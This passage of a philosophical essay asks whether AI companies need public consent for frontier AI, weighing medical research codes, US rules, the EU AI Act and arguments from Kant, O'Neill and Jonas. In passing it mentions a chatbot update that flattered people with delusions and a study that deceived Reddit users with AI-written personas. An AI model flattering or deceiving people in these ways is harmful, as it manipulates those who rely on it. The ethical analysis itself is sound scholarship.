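The Association has revised the Declaration several times, most recently in October 2024. Jack Resneck Jr., who led the revision, explains in the World Medical Association's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* (2024) that earlier versions addressed physicians, while the Association now calls on everyone involved in medical research, including teams and organisations, to uphold the Declaration's principles. The revisers also asked researchers to engage with communities and consider how they distribute the benefits, risks and burdens of their work, and they adopted what the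 Association calls participant-centred language. That language is hard to apply to the charge against the AI companies, since people who don't know they are in an experiment can hardly be called participants.

The Declaration covers research on human data as well as on people and their tissues, according to *The 2024 Revision of the Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), an editorial in a medical journal. It is a code for medical research, so a company does not have to follow it merely because it studies its users' conversations. The Declaration would apply to a company that ran a clinical trial of a chatbot as a treatment for depression, but not to one whose general-purpose chatbot millions of depressed people happen to confide in.

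In the United States, the main impulse for reform was the scandal over the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which researchers from the 1940s withheld effective treatment from poor black men so they could keep observing the disease. In 1974 Congress created a national commission to identify the ethical principles behind research on people, and its 1979 *Belmont Report* named three. Respect for persons requires researchers to let people choose what will happen to them, and therefore to obtain their consent. Beneficence requires researchers to avoid harm and to weigh risks against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets its benefits.

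The commission thought research shouldn't unduly involve people from groups unlikely to benefit from its results. The farmer who has never been online may therefore have a complaint under the principle of justice, since she shares the catastrophic risk of frontier AI but gets few of its benefits. This complaint is separate from the one about consent, and paying her some of the profits might largely resolve it.

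The commission also noted that "experimental" has more than one meaning, which does more damage to the critic's argument. It defined research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis, permit conclusions to be drawn and so contribute to generalizable knowledge. A surgeon who tries a new technique on a patient because she thinks it will help him isn't doing research in this sense. The commission wrote that a procedure is not automatically research because it is new or untested. A critic who grants that AI is an experiment only in the broad sense, and then applies the research rules to it, makes the inference the commission rejected.

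The commission still wanted doctors to make radically new procedures the object of formal research at an early stage, to find out whether they are safe and effective. The surgeon also needs her patient's consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as a condition for substantial interventions in a competent adult's body or private sphere, in ordinary treatment as well as in trials. Similarly, an AI company that says "we are selling a product, not running a study" has shown that the research rules don't apply to it, but not that it may act on people without their consent.

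In a footnote to the Belmont Report, the commission declined to make policy on "social experimentation", because its problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioural research, and left the subject to a successor body. The commission probably had government programmes in mind. Between 1968 and 1982, as van de Poel mentions, the United States ran the Income Maintenance Experiments, which researchers set up as randomised trials as far as possible. A critic who wants to extend medicine's rules to social experiments therefore can't cite the Belmont Report as having already done so, although the footnote doesn't imply that such experiments may go ahead without consent.

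### Who counts as a research subject

Most American research agencies follow a regulation called the Common Rule. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets out its version in *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). An ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board, must approve any research the rule covers unless one of several exemptions applies.

HHS defines research much as the Belmont commission did, as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Someone whose chatbot conversations a company studies could easily meet the second condition. It is less clear that the company is doing research. A company that only wants to know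 which of two versions its customers prefer is learning about its product, but one whose staff publish a paper on how chatbots change people's opinions is plainly contributing to generalizable knowledge.

Bystanders such as the farmer aren't human subjects on any reading, so the Common Rule wouldn't protect them.

The rule also limits what a committee may consider. The committee must judge whether the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge, but HHS tells committees not to count the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge, such as effects on public policy. The restriction makes sense for a study of drug sentencing, which a committee might otherwise block because its members dislike the likely political conclusions. But if a company studied how people respond to a persuasive model and used the findings to build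 a far more persuasive one, the committee would, on a plain reading, have to ignore what the later model might do. So even if every AI company submitted its work to an ethics committee under the Common Rule, the committee might never examine the risk that most alarms Bengio and Yampolskiy.

Medical researchers have experience with risks to bystanders, particularly in challenge studies, in which they deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares these with online studies that expose people to bots or conspiracy theories. In the medical studies, volunteers give informed consent, and researchers are expected to tell them about the risks to third parties, use the lowest effective dose of the pathogen, and monitor them so that they don't spread it. Containing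 the infection protects the volunteers' neighbours, who haven't consented.

If frontier AI were a challenge study, bystanders would be entitled to containment, which here means security and testing in closed environments. A company could provide both without asking anyone outside for consent. But researchers can go without the neighbours' consent only because containment reduces the neighbours' risk to almost nothing. Nobody would let a laboratory infect volunteers with a lethal virus and then send them home while they could still infect others.

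### The waiver for minimal risk

The Common Rule lets an ethics committee waive consent. HHS requires the committee to find that the research involves no more than minimal risk, that it could not practicably be done without the waiver, and that the waiver won't adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare. If the study uses identifiable information, the committee must also find that the research could not practicably be done with the identifying details removed. Where appropriate, researchers must give the subjects additional information afterwards.

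A typical case is a study of old hospital records. The researchers may need the files of 50,000 patients, many of whom have moved or died. The patients run little risk if the researchers keep the files secure.

Frontier AI easily meets the practicability condition, since no company could get informed consent from everyone its models might affect. But a committee has to find that all the conditions hold, and defenders sometimes talk as if this one were enough. The committee can't approve a dangerous study under this waiver just because getting consent is impracticable.

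Frontier AI does not meet the minimal-risk standard, at least where catastrophic risk is concerned. HHS defines minimal risk as risk whose probability and magnitude are no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. Changing the colour of a chatbot's buttons qualifies, but a change that makes the chatbot flatter people who have delusions probably doesn't, although OpenAI might have thought beforehand that it did. Human extinction is not a harm that people ordinarily encounter, however small the probability, and those who worry about it don't think the probability is especially small.

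A defender could answer that daily life already includes a risk of nuclear war, and that frontier AI adds little to it. But by this reasoning, the standard loosens as daily life becomes more dangerous. Once AI companies have exposed everyone to a risk for a few years, it becomes part of daily life, and the risk from the next release looks minimal by comparison.

Sometimes a company could meet every condition. Most A/B tests carry so little risk that a committee would probably waive consent if asked. In December 2023, *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* introduced a similar waiver for low-risk trials of products regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), such as medicines and medical devices. So premise 2 is too strong, even within medicine. The critic could repair it by limiting it to experiments that carry more than minimal risk. The argument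 would still work if the critic can show that frontier AI is such an experiment.

### Emergencies

Some dangerous research goes ahead without consent. A person whose heart has stopped can't consent to a clinical trial, and doctors have minutes to act. If doctors could never test treatments on such patients, they would have to keep using ones that may not work. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) created what the agency called a narrow exception for these cases.

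The current rule, the eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* (2026), allows research without consent only under strict conditions. The subjects must be in a life-threatening situation for which the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. Their medical condition must prevent them from consenting, treatment must be too urgent to wait until a representative can be reached, and there must be no reasonable way to identify likely subjects in advance. The research must offer the subjects a prospect of direct benefit, supported by animal and other earlier studies. Researchers must consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place, announce their plans and the risks publicly before it starts, and publish the results. An independent committee must monitor the data.

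Defenders of rapid AI development sometimes make an argument that resembles the first of these conditions. They say that millions of people die every year of diseases AI might help cure, so waiting leads to more deaths. The passenger with the heart attack in the altered version of Häggström's taxi ride faced a similar danger from delay. If we accept this argument, and also accept that laboratory tests of a model can replace animal studies, then most people alive would have some prospect of a direct benefit, though a healthy young person has less to gain from a cure than someone with cancer.

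The exception still wouldn't cover frontier AI, because the people concerned are conscious. The regulation excuses researchers from asking patients who can't answer, not people who could answer but are too numerous to reach. Even for patients who can't answer, researchers must keep trying to contact a representative while the treatment could still work and, where feasible, give a family member the chance to object. They must also tell the patient about the trial as soon as possible, and the patient may then leave it without penalty.

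AI companies could most readily copy the requirements for consultation and disclosure. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E*, a guide for the university's own researchers, describes the community as in essence "consenting" under this arrangement, although the regulation requires researchers to consult the community and doesn't give it a vote. Even so, the exception shows that when people couldn't be asked for consent, medical regulators required researchers to consult others instead.

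### Trials on whole communities

Getting consent is also difficult when a measure reaches everyone in a place at once. A researcher testing whether fluoride in the water supply prevents tooth decay can't easily give it to one household and not the next, but she can randomly assign some towns to get fluoride and leave others as they are. Statisticians call this a cluster randomised trial. People in the towns that get fluoride have no practical way to refuse it except by buying bottled water.

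Cluster randomized trials, which assign whole groups such as towns or schools to an intervention, are the medical research that most resembles the release of a new technology. The Common Rule has no special exception for them. HHS counts changing someone's environment for research as an intervention, so residents whom the researchers also collect information about are subjects, and the researchers need either their consent or the ordinary waiver. The Ottawa Statement of 2012, a set of guidelines for these trials, allows a mayor or a headteacher to give permission for a group to take part, but not to consent on its members' behalf. Researchers can therefore run such a trial without consent only if the risk is minimal. Frontier AI doesn't meet that condition because its risks are more than minimal.

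Governments have kept more freedom for themselves. A separate waiver lets a committee drop consent for research on public benefit or service programmes if state or local officials run or approve the research and it couldn't practicably go ahead otherwise. The research doesn't have to be minimal-risk. Many federal projects of the same type are exempt from the rule altogether. In 1982 HHS waived its requirements for projects that tested the effect of charging patients fees under Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The fees could presumably put some of these patients off seeing a doctor, so the risk may not have been trivial.

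A city that used a chatbot to process housing benefit claims, and tested it on claimants, could perhaps use this waiver. A company that releases a chatbot to the world couldn't, because its product isn't a public programme and no official has approved the test. The waiver probably exists because voters can remove officials who experiment on them badly, a power they don't have over AI executives such as Sam Altman.

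### Who has to follow the rules

In the United States, these rules do not cover most of what AI companies do. The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. The FDA's rules apply to trials of the products it oversees, such as drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. Neither applies when a company tests a new chatbot with its own money, unless the chatbot counts as a medical device.

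In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology* (2024), Joost Mollen, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, collects complaints about this gap. Mollen quotes the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who observed in 2013 that academics must follow robust ethical rules even when their experiments are meant to benefit the people in them. A company that uses the same techniques on thousands of consumers doesn't have to follow such rules, even if it intends to profit at their expense.

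Facebook's study of emotional contagion fell into this gap in the rules. Two of the researchers had ties to Cornell University, whose ethics committee decided that the study needed no review because Facebook had collected the data independently and the academics were working with an existing dataset. The rules therefore allowed a university to take part in an experiment that a university ethics committee might never have approved.

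Premise 2 is therefore false as a description of how American law treats most commercial AI. But the critic means it as a moral claim and can say that the law is inconsistent. A user has the same interest in not being manipulated whether a federally funded researcher or a company employee is doing it.

### The boundary problem

But consistency can also weaken the critic's case. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson asked in 2011 why society holds research to stricter ethical standards than the same act done for another purpose. A sociologist needs a committee's approval to interview people about their divorces, but a journalist who asks the same questions doesn't. Hansson found similar pairs in fishing, traffic, town planning, sport and business. He called this the boundary problem of research ethics.

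The critic's appeal to research ethics has an unstable basis if no special feature of research explains why AI companies doing it would have a duty to obtain consent.

Mollen points out that the rules also divide researchers, covering universities but leaving out most companies and some public bodies. He considers four differences that might justify this, including the danger of the research, its setting and its aims. But company research can also be dangerous, as when Uber's test car killed a pedestrian. Universities and companies both test technology in streets and on websites, and researchers at either can be after profit, social benefit or the satisfaction of curiosity.

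The fourth difference is professional role. Scientists may owe the public more than companies do because the public pays them, or because they have to protect people's trust in science. Mollen replies that companies also use public roads and need public trust. He adds that if duties depended on how each profession sees itself, the professions most willing to accept duties would have the heaviest ones. He admits that this part of his argument is somewhat inconclusive.

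Mollen's other argument doesn't depend on it. As long as the rules differ, partners in a joint project can give the ethically awkward work to whoever has the fewest obligations, as a firm might book its profits in a tax haven. He doesn't accuse the Cornell researchers of doing this on purpose, but notes that others could. He concludes that all researchers who test technology on the public should face similar ethical demands.

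Mollen acknowledges that this conclusion leaves open whether companies should face stricter rules or universities looser ones. He quotes the law professor James Grimmelmann, who wrote that if corporate experiments on social media need no consent or oversight, "we should be having a conversation about exempting academics, too". Mollen thinks the case for raising standards is stronger but leaves others to make it. He also concedes that there is little evidence that ethics rules reduce harm.

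The complaint that research rules are too strict has some merit, but it is mostly about research with little risk. The FDA's 2023 waiver was a step towards relaxing the rules, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a wider retreat from demanding consent standards, especially in research. The people in Meyer's experiments who objected to comparing two harmless hospital policies perhaps should have objected less. But someone can think it absurd to make a historian fill in forms before an interview without thinking that doctors may infect patients without asking. Neither side of this dispute has much reason to want no rules for a technology that might kill people.

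Outside research, societies usually handle serious risks by setting safety standards. A chemical plant needs a licence and inspections, but its owners don't need consent from everyone downwind. If Mollen is right that the label "research" makes no moral difference, AI companies might owe the public the same kind of safety standards, and critics would have to explain why they must get its consent as well.

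In his doctoral thesis, *Prototype Ethics*, Mollen (2025) argues that tests of technology in public places need ethical guidelines and independent oversight, but that researchers couldn't uphold informed consent or the right to withdraw without severely altering what they do. Van de Poel goes further, citing an argument by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues that consent is neither necessary nor sufficient even for clinical research. The rules support this argument, since they permit emergency trials without consent, and point 5 of the Nuremberg Code forbids some experiments on people who have given it.

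A more modest version of premise 2 survives. If an experiment puts people at more than minimal risk and they are able to give or refuse consent, the experimenters need their consent unless there is a special justification and some other safeguard. The medical rules support this fairly well for the people researchers study, but much less well for bystanders.

### Real-world tests under the EU AI Act

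The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a consent rule specifically for AI. The Act applies to companies regardless of who funds them, so it closes part of the gap that Mollen criticizes. Article 60 allows companies to test certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market, such as systems used for choosing between job applicants, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness and policing.

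The conditions resemble those for a clinical trial. The company must get a national authority to approve its plan, though no reply within 30 days generally counts as approval. It must register the test and finish within six months, which it can extend once by another six. It must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and participants can withdraw at any time and have their data deleted. Unlike the Common Rule, the Act doesn't itself require approval from an ethics committee.

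The company must also obtain informed consent from the people in the test, and Article 61 sets out how. They must agree freely and before they take part. The company must first tell them in clear terms about the test's aims, conditions and duration, any inconvenience it might cause them, their right to refuse or leave, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. It must also document the consent and give them a copy. Law enforcement is an exception, because asking for consent might make the test impossible. The police can then go ahead without it if neither the test nor its outcome harms the people in it, but they must delete those people's data afterwards.

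Mollen sees these conditions as a possible model for other real-world research, partly because a company that wants to sell its system has a financial reason to comply. He also finds them vague in places and asks what consent is worth when a person has few alternatives, a fair question about job applicants.

Under the Act as adopted, both articles apply from 2 August 2026, as do most of its other provisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties on high-risk systems until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. It also proposed letting makers of such products run real-world tests under Article 60. Neither proposal would remove the consent requirement in Article 61.

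Neither would extend it to frontier AI in general. The Act regulates general-purpose models separately, and requires developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce systemic risks, but not to get anyone's permission. Articles 60 and 61 also protect only the people who take part in a test. A bystander, such as a pedestrian endangered by a test, would have to rely on the rest of the law.

A release isn't a test in the Act's sense either, even when the developer says it is releasing the model to learn. A company that tries out its recruitment software on 200 applicants needs written agreement from each one. Once the software has met the Act's requirements and gone on sale, employers can use it on two million applicants, who have a right to know about it but no right under the Act to refuse. In medicine, by contrast, any competent patient can still refuse a drug after a regulator has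 approved it.

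## The Kantian reasons for requiring consent

Plato thought that a sick person should go to a doctor and follow the doctor's directions. Modern medicine instead lets the patient make the final decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this needs explaining, since it allows one layperson to overrule a roomful of physicians on a medical question.

The reason for requiring consent also determines whom researchers must ask. If consent is meant to stop researchers from using people, they need to ask only the people they use. If it is meant to keep people safe, they may have to ask everyone the research endangers, including a farmer who has never been online.

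### Using people as material

The best-known explanation comes from Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1785 that we must always treat people as ends and never merely as means, a principle known as the formula of humanity. A taxi passenger uses the driver as a means of getting to the airport, but not merely as a means, because the driver took the job for his own reasons and can turn the fare down. A bank robber who forces a driver to take him there at gunpoint does use the driver merely as a means.

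Under the formula, it is wrong for a scientist to infect a prisoner to watch the disease develop, because she treats him much as she treats the culture in her Petri dish, as material for a purpose he doesn't share. If he understands the study and agrees to it, he has at least had the chance to make its purpose his own. Barber (1967), in *Experimenting with humans*, listed the Kantian principle among the reasons most people recoil from such experiments, along with the sanctity of life and horror at the Nazi doctors.

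None of the research codes mentions Kant. The Belmont Report comes closest to him with its principle of respect for persons, but much of what the other codes say has different origins. The Nuremberg Code's ban on force and deceit resembles ordinary criminal law. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo had already written in 1914 that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. The Declaration of Helsinki began as guidance from doctors to doctors.

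Another motive was to prevent abuse before it damaged medicine. In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthesiologist at Harvard, described 22 experiments on people who had not been told enough about the risks or did not know they were subjects. Palmieri writes in *Treating the Body as a Thing* that Beecher wanted scientists to regulate themselves so that outsiders would not impose restrictions that slowed research. So a critic of the AI companies who appeals to the codes isn't necessarily appealing to Kant. She may be relying on the law of assault, and a company doesn't break that law by releasing a chatbot.

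### Actual and possible consent

Kant connected respect for people with treating them only in ways they *could* agree to, whether or not they had in fact agreed. People often take his formula of humanity to mean instead that nobody may do anything to others without their consent.

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill developed this idea in her 1985 essay *Between consenting adults*. On her account, a plan must leave the other person able to agree or refuse. Deception and coercion fail this test because they work only by taking that choice away. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard similarly argued a year later that a man who borrows money on a false promise prevents the lender from choosing whether to contribute to what the borrower is really doing.

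Actual and possible consent can lead to different verdicts on the same case, as an example from the philosopher Samuel Kahn shows. Suppose a man tries to get 20 dollars from a friend with a promise to repay her that he doesn't intend to keep. She knows he is lying but gives him the money anyway. She actually consented to giving him the money, so by that standard he did nothing wrong. But she couldn't have consented to the deceit, because if they had arranged it together, it would not have been deceit. He tried to use her merely as a means, even though he failed to fool her.

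The verdicts can also differ the other way round. An ambulance crew that treats an unconscious man doesn't have his actual consent, but the treatment doesn't depend on keeping him from refusing.

The Zurich researchers fail both tests. The people on the forum had not consented, and none of them could have agreed to be deceived by a particular fake trauma counsellor, because knowing about it would have prevented the deception. A company that concealed a known danger to get people to sign up would also fail the test of possible consent, even if its users had formally agreed to its terms.

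A company that releases a model openly, with warnings, is harder to judge. It doesn't have the farmer's actual consent, and whether she could consent depends on what "could" means. If it means that a sensible person might agree, the release probably passes the possible-consent test, because many sensible people favour it. If it means that she has a real chance to refuse, as O'Neill and Korsgaard intend, the release fails, but so does a motorist who drives past her house without asking. Korsgaard's wording suggests that the test barely applies to either case, because Korsgaard was concerned with people who contribute to someone else's plan, and the farmer contributes nothing to the motorist's journey or the company's release.

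### Consent as a waiver

O'Neill later came to think that bioethicists expected too much of consent. In their 2007 book *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, she and Neil Manson argued that consent works by waiving particular duties that people already owe each other, so it has a role only where such a duty exists. A dentist, for example, normally has a duty not to drill into anyone's teeth. A patient who consents waives this duty for one dentist and one tooth, and everyone else still has a duty not to drill.

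On this view, someone who complains that a company didn't get consent must name the duty that consent would have waived. A city council that renames a street has no duty to residents to keep the old name, so it doesn't need their consent. Manson and O'Neill had in mind duties against assault, deceit, coercion and exploitation. These duties protect chatbot users whom a company secretly manipulates. The company hasn't deceived or coerced the farmer, so the only plausible duty in her case is a duty not to endanger her.

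The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for this account. If a doctor explains an operation clearly but then notices that the patient has misunderstood a serious risk, she ought to explain it again, even though she hasn't deceived or coerced anyone. Preventing abuse therefore can't be the only purpose of consent, though it could be one of several.

Waivers are also narrow. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, points out that people consent to an action under some description, and their consent doesn't automatically extend to its consequences. A patient may agree to a genetic test without having agreed to receive bad news, especially if nobody told her what a positive result would mean. O'Neill concludes that since we consent to rather little, "rather little can be legitimated by appeal to consent". Someone who agrees to let a company study his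 conversations hasn't thereby agreed to whatever the company builds with the results. But this also makes consent less useful to the critics who demand it, because a form that covered the consequences of frontier AI would have to describe them, and it might be that nobody knows what they are.

In a 2003 paper on the limits of informed consent, O'Neill added that individual consent can't govern goods and risks that a whole population shares. A city can't supply cleaner water only to the households that want it, and it can't ask each resident to approve its food safety rules. Such standards have to be the same for everyone, so the authorities must justify them in some other way.

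Catastrophic risk from AI is shared in this sense, because no company can expose only the people who agree to it. If consent is a waiver, a company that can't obtain it still has whatever duty the consent would have waived. For example, a water company that can't get everyone's consent to the level of chlorine still mustn't poison them.

### Jonas on who should volunteer

Hans Jonas thought that consent alone was not enough, even for research subjects. Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-born Jewish philosopher who taught at the New School in New York. He had recently published a book on the philosophy of biology when the American Academy of Arts and Sciences invited him to speak about human experimentation in 1968. His lecture became the essay "Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects", which appeared in 1969.

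Jonas objected that an experiment makes someone "a passive thing merely to be acted on", as Palmieri quotes him, a sample that stands in for other people. He didn't object to making people a means, which he said happens "in social contexts of all kinds". In the transcript of the *Sixth Meeting* (2002) of the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American president, the chairman, Leon Kass, recalls that Jonas compared the research subject with a conscripted soldier. The soldier also serves other people's purposes under orders, but he is still acting and understands what he is doing.

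Averting a disaster might justify treating a person as a sample, but Jonas thought that most medical research was closer to improving things than to averting disaster. "Progress is an optional goal, not an unconditional commitment," he wrote. He thought slower progress against disease would be terrible for the people who were ill but wouldn't threaten society, whereas losing important moral values in the rush for cures would. He also thought that our descendants have a right to an unplundered planet but not to new miracle cures.

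So society may ask for volunteers, but it has no right to them. Jonas thought that even asking for volunteers came close to conscription, because patients find it hard to refuse the doctors they depend on. In his view, an experiment is acceptable when the subject permits it, shares its purpose and wants it to succeed.

This led him to propose an order for recruiting subjects. Researchers should volunteer first, since they understand the work and care about it most. After them come other educated and motivated people who can easily say no. The sick come last, and only for research on their own disease. He held that researchers must never use unconscious patients.

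Janet Rowley, a cancer researcher on the President's Council, said that this overlooked patients who are desperate to try anything new, and that doctors can now treat childhood leukaemia so well because of such patients. The philosopher Alfonso Gómez-Lobo replied that Jonas doesn't count an untried therapy as experimentation if the established ones have failed. Gilbert Meilaender, an ethicist, worried about these patients because "nobody is handier than the desperate man". The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser mentioned a review of early cancer trials in which only about 4 to 6% of subjects stood to benefit directly, and even then the benefit was a smaller tumour, not necessarily a longer life. Many of those who enrol believe the trial will help them. Gómez-Lobo's answer works for a doctor who is trying to save a patient, but less well for an early trial whose main purpose is to find out how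 toxic a drug is.

An AI company following Jonas's order would try a new model on its own staff first, then on well-informed volunteers, and on lonely or depressed people last. A public release follows no such order, and lonely people may well be among the first to sign up. But Jonas was writing about people who serve as samples, so his order doesn't include the farmer.

### Humanity as a stake in a wager

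A few years later, in *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1973) turned to people outside any experiment. He argued that earlier ethics had dealt with people who were alive at the same time and had some contact with each other. Moral philosophers had assumed that there would always be human beings, and modern technology had made this uncertain.

Jonas thought Kant's ethics couldn't rule out sacrificing later generations. Kant held that we should act only on principles that we could will as a law for everyone, and Jonas read this as a test of logical consistency. Lying promises fail the test, because if everybody made them, nobody would believe a promise. But there is no contradiction in the idea of humanity ending, or in people now securing their own happiness in a way that prevents later generations from existing. Jonas listed Kant's formula of humanity among the older rules that cover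 only people alive at the same time. That limit matters less for AI than he might have expected, because a catastrophe would also kill the eight billion people alive now.

Jonas proposed a new imperative and worded it four ways, the plainest being "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". He addressed it more to public policy than to private conduct. In his book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he put it in terms of gambling. According to *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of the English edition in the Claremont Review of Books, he wrote that the existence or essence of humanity must never be "made a stake in the hazards of action".

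This principle doesn't depend on consent, most obviously because people who don't exist yet can't give it. But Jonas didn't think their agreement would settle the matter either. If our descendants had lost their human dignity and didn't mind, he argued, "the absence of protest would then itself be the gravest accusation", since we might have shaped their wishes.

His deeper reason concerns responsibility itself. As *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) reconstructs the argument, human beings are the only creatures we know of that can take responsibility. Responsibility therefore exists only as long as they do, and the first duty of anyone who has it is to make sure that somebody will have it in future. People owe this duty to what Jonas called the "Idea of Man", not to particular individuals, so it seems that no individuals can waive it. If all four people in Häggström's taxi wanted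 to jump the bridge, the driver might be entitled to try. But if the taxi contained the whole of humanity, Jonas would forbid the jump even if everyone in it agreed.

It is hard to know how strictly to take Jonas's principle. He recommended a "heuristics of fear", which means imagining the worst outcomes vividly and, when forecasts differ, following the gloomier one. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which governments act against a serious risk before the science is certain and adjust their measures as they learn more. For Jonas, the mere possibility of the worst was enough. Taken literally, that would rule out Häggström's manoeuvre with a 10<sup>-30</sup> chance of disaster. It might even rule out stopping AI development, if advanced AI could conceivably save humanity from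 something else. A critic who wants to use Jonas's principle has to add a threshold that he didn't supply.

Jonas's argument also has weak foundations. He relied on the intuition that anyone who sees a newborn baby recognises a duty to care for it, and some people may not feel this. Guillaume thinks that Jonas assumed a rational metaphysics was possible without really establishing it. But few people need a metaphysical proof to agree that nobody should risk human extinction for a better product. If that is right, the critic has a strong objection to frontier AI, but it is separate from premise 2, because the companies would be just as wrong if everyone had consented.

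### How far the other reasons reach

Philosophers have offered several other reasons for requiring consent, and each of them turns premise 2 into a slightly different claim.

| Why consent matters | Does this cover a bystander? | What premise 2 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use people merely as means | No | Experimenters need the consent of the people they use |
| Autonomy | Only if the decision is hers to make | Experimenters need consent for whatever a person has the right to decide |
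| Protection from harm | Yes | Experimenters need consent or some other protection that works as well |
| Protection from exploitation | Rarely | Experimenters need consent where they would otherwise take unfair advantage of someone |
| Rights over one's body | If serious risk counts as a violation | Experimenters need consent before they touch or seriously endanger someone's body |
| Freedom from arbitrary power | Yes | Experimenters may not hold unchecked power over people who have no say |

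In bioethics, autonomy means running one's own life according to one's own plans. Kant meant something more demanding, which O'Neill describes as reasoned choice and not just independent choice. An AI catastrophe would end all the farmer's plans, but autonomy doesn't give people a say in everything that affects them. A patient on a waiting list may autonomously decide to have the next available kidney, but it still belongs to the person ahead of her. The critic has to show that the farmer has a right to decide whether others may expose her to this risk, and once he has shown that, the appeal to autonomy adds little.

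If the reason for requiring consent is to protect people from harm, it easily covers the farmer, but other protections could replace consent. Patients can protect themselves by refusing treatment because they know their own interests and usually care about them more than the doctor does. The farmer knows nothing about training runs, so a competent inspector would probably protect her better than a consent form. That is roughly what Bengio asked for. Protection from harm also doesn't explain some of the clearest duties in medicine, such as the duty not to force a life-saving blood transfusion on a competent Jehovah's Witness.

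The farmer has little reason to complain of exploitation. A company may well exploit users if it uses their loneliness to keep them talking, but it doesn't profit from the farmer being in danger.

Rights over the body go back to John Locke, who wrote that "every Man has a Property in his own Person". Killing the farmer would certainly violate such a right, but it is less clear whether putting her at risk would. If every risk counts as a trespass, nobody may drive past her house, but if only injury counts, the company does her no wrong until the catastrophe happens, when it will be too late for her to object. The sensible answer is that serious risks count and trivial ones don't, but that doesn't follow from the idea of ownership, since walking across someone's lawn is trespass even if it does no damage.

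Bioethicists rarely appeal to freedom from arbitrary power, though political philosophers often do. The idea fits the charge against the AI companies rather well, because if a dozen people can gamble with the farmer's life without answering to her, they have power over her even if the gamble succeeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that doctors whom a hospital supervises closely, and who couldn't mistreat anyone with impunity, still need their patients' consent. This shows that freedom from arbitrary power isn't the only reason for requiring consent in medicine. It also suggests that courts, regulators and voters could remove the farmer's grievance without anyone asking her personally.

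### Exposure without use

A defender of the companies can accept everything Kant wrote about using people and still point out that nobody is using the farmer. OpenAI would earn just as much if its technology could never affect her. Similarly, a hospital that tests a live-virus vaccine doesn't use the volunteer's flatmate, who could catch the virus, and would much prefer him to be away that week.

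This is correct, but Kant also said that we must treat people as ends, and a company can fail to do that without using anyone, for instance by leaving the farmer's survival out of its calculations. If the company took her safety seriously, worked hard to reduce the risk and then decided that the benefits were worth the remaining risk, however, it might satisfy this part of the formula without asking her.

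The critic would do better to reply that people can have a right not to be put in serious danger, whether or not anyone uses them. A drunk driver doesn't use the pedestrians he passes, and would rather the streets were empty. He still wrongs them, arguably even if he hits no one. People can also waive this right. A stunt performer who agrees to stand in the path of a speeding car can't complain about the danger the way a passer-by could.

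This fits Manson and O'Neill's account, in which consent waives a duty that already exists. The farmer hasn't waived the duty not to endanger people. For bystanders, premise 2 becomes the claim that nobody may expose people to serious risk without their consent, unless there is a special justification and some other safeguard.

That version doesn't mention experiments, so the critic no longer needs premise 1 for bystanders, and it doesn't matter whether Kroes is right that a new technology has no experimenter. But the critic now has to show that the risk is serious. The people on the Reddit forum could object to the Zurich study even if it did them no harm, because the researchers had deceived them, whereas the farmer has no such complaint if the danger to her was always trivial.

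## Whether people have already consented

People often consent without answering a question. A man who rolls up his sleeve for a nurse, for example, has agreed to the injection. Premise 3 therefore needs an argument, even though hardly anyone remembers an AI company asking permission to expose them to a catastrophe. More than a billion people now use AI, many of them after clicking a button to accept the terms.

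The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong examines a similar problem in *Consenting to Geoengineering*. Geoengineering is the deliberate alteration of the climate, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and it too would affect everyone, including people who had never heard of the plan. Wong distinguishes explicit consent, which people express, from implied consent, which others infer from their conduct, and hypothetical consent, which people would give under specified conditions. A defender of the AI companies can appeal to any of these.

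### Accepting the terms of service

Explicit consent requires everyone affected to endorse the decision itself. Wong notes that approving of the institution making the decision doesn't seem to be enough, since a legitimate institution can still make illegitimate decisions. So even someone who admires OpenAI would still need to consent to each release.

The closest thing to consent in practice is accepting a company's terms of service. How well that works as informed consent depends on who is accepting.

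| | Adult user | Child | Employee told to use AI | Person who never uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Covers the service, not catastrophic risk | The same, in language meant for adults | Perhaps only to the employer | None |
| Understanding | Poor if she doesn't read the terms | Unlikely | Poor | None |
| Voluntariness | Usually | Doubtful if a school requires it | Weak if her job depends on it | Nobody offers her a choice |
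| Competence | Yes | Not for a decision like this | Yes | Usually |
| Permission | Yes, by clicking | A click, or a parent's agreement | Often the employer's | None |

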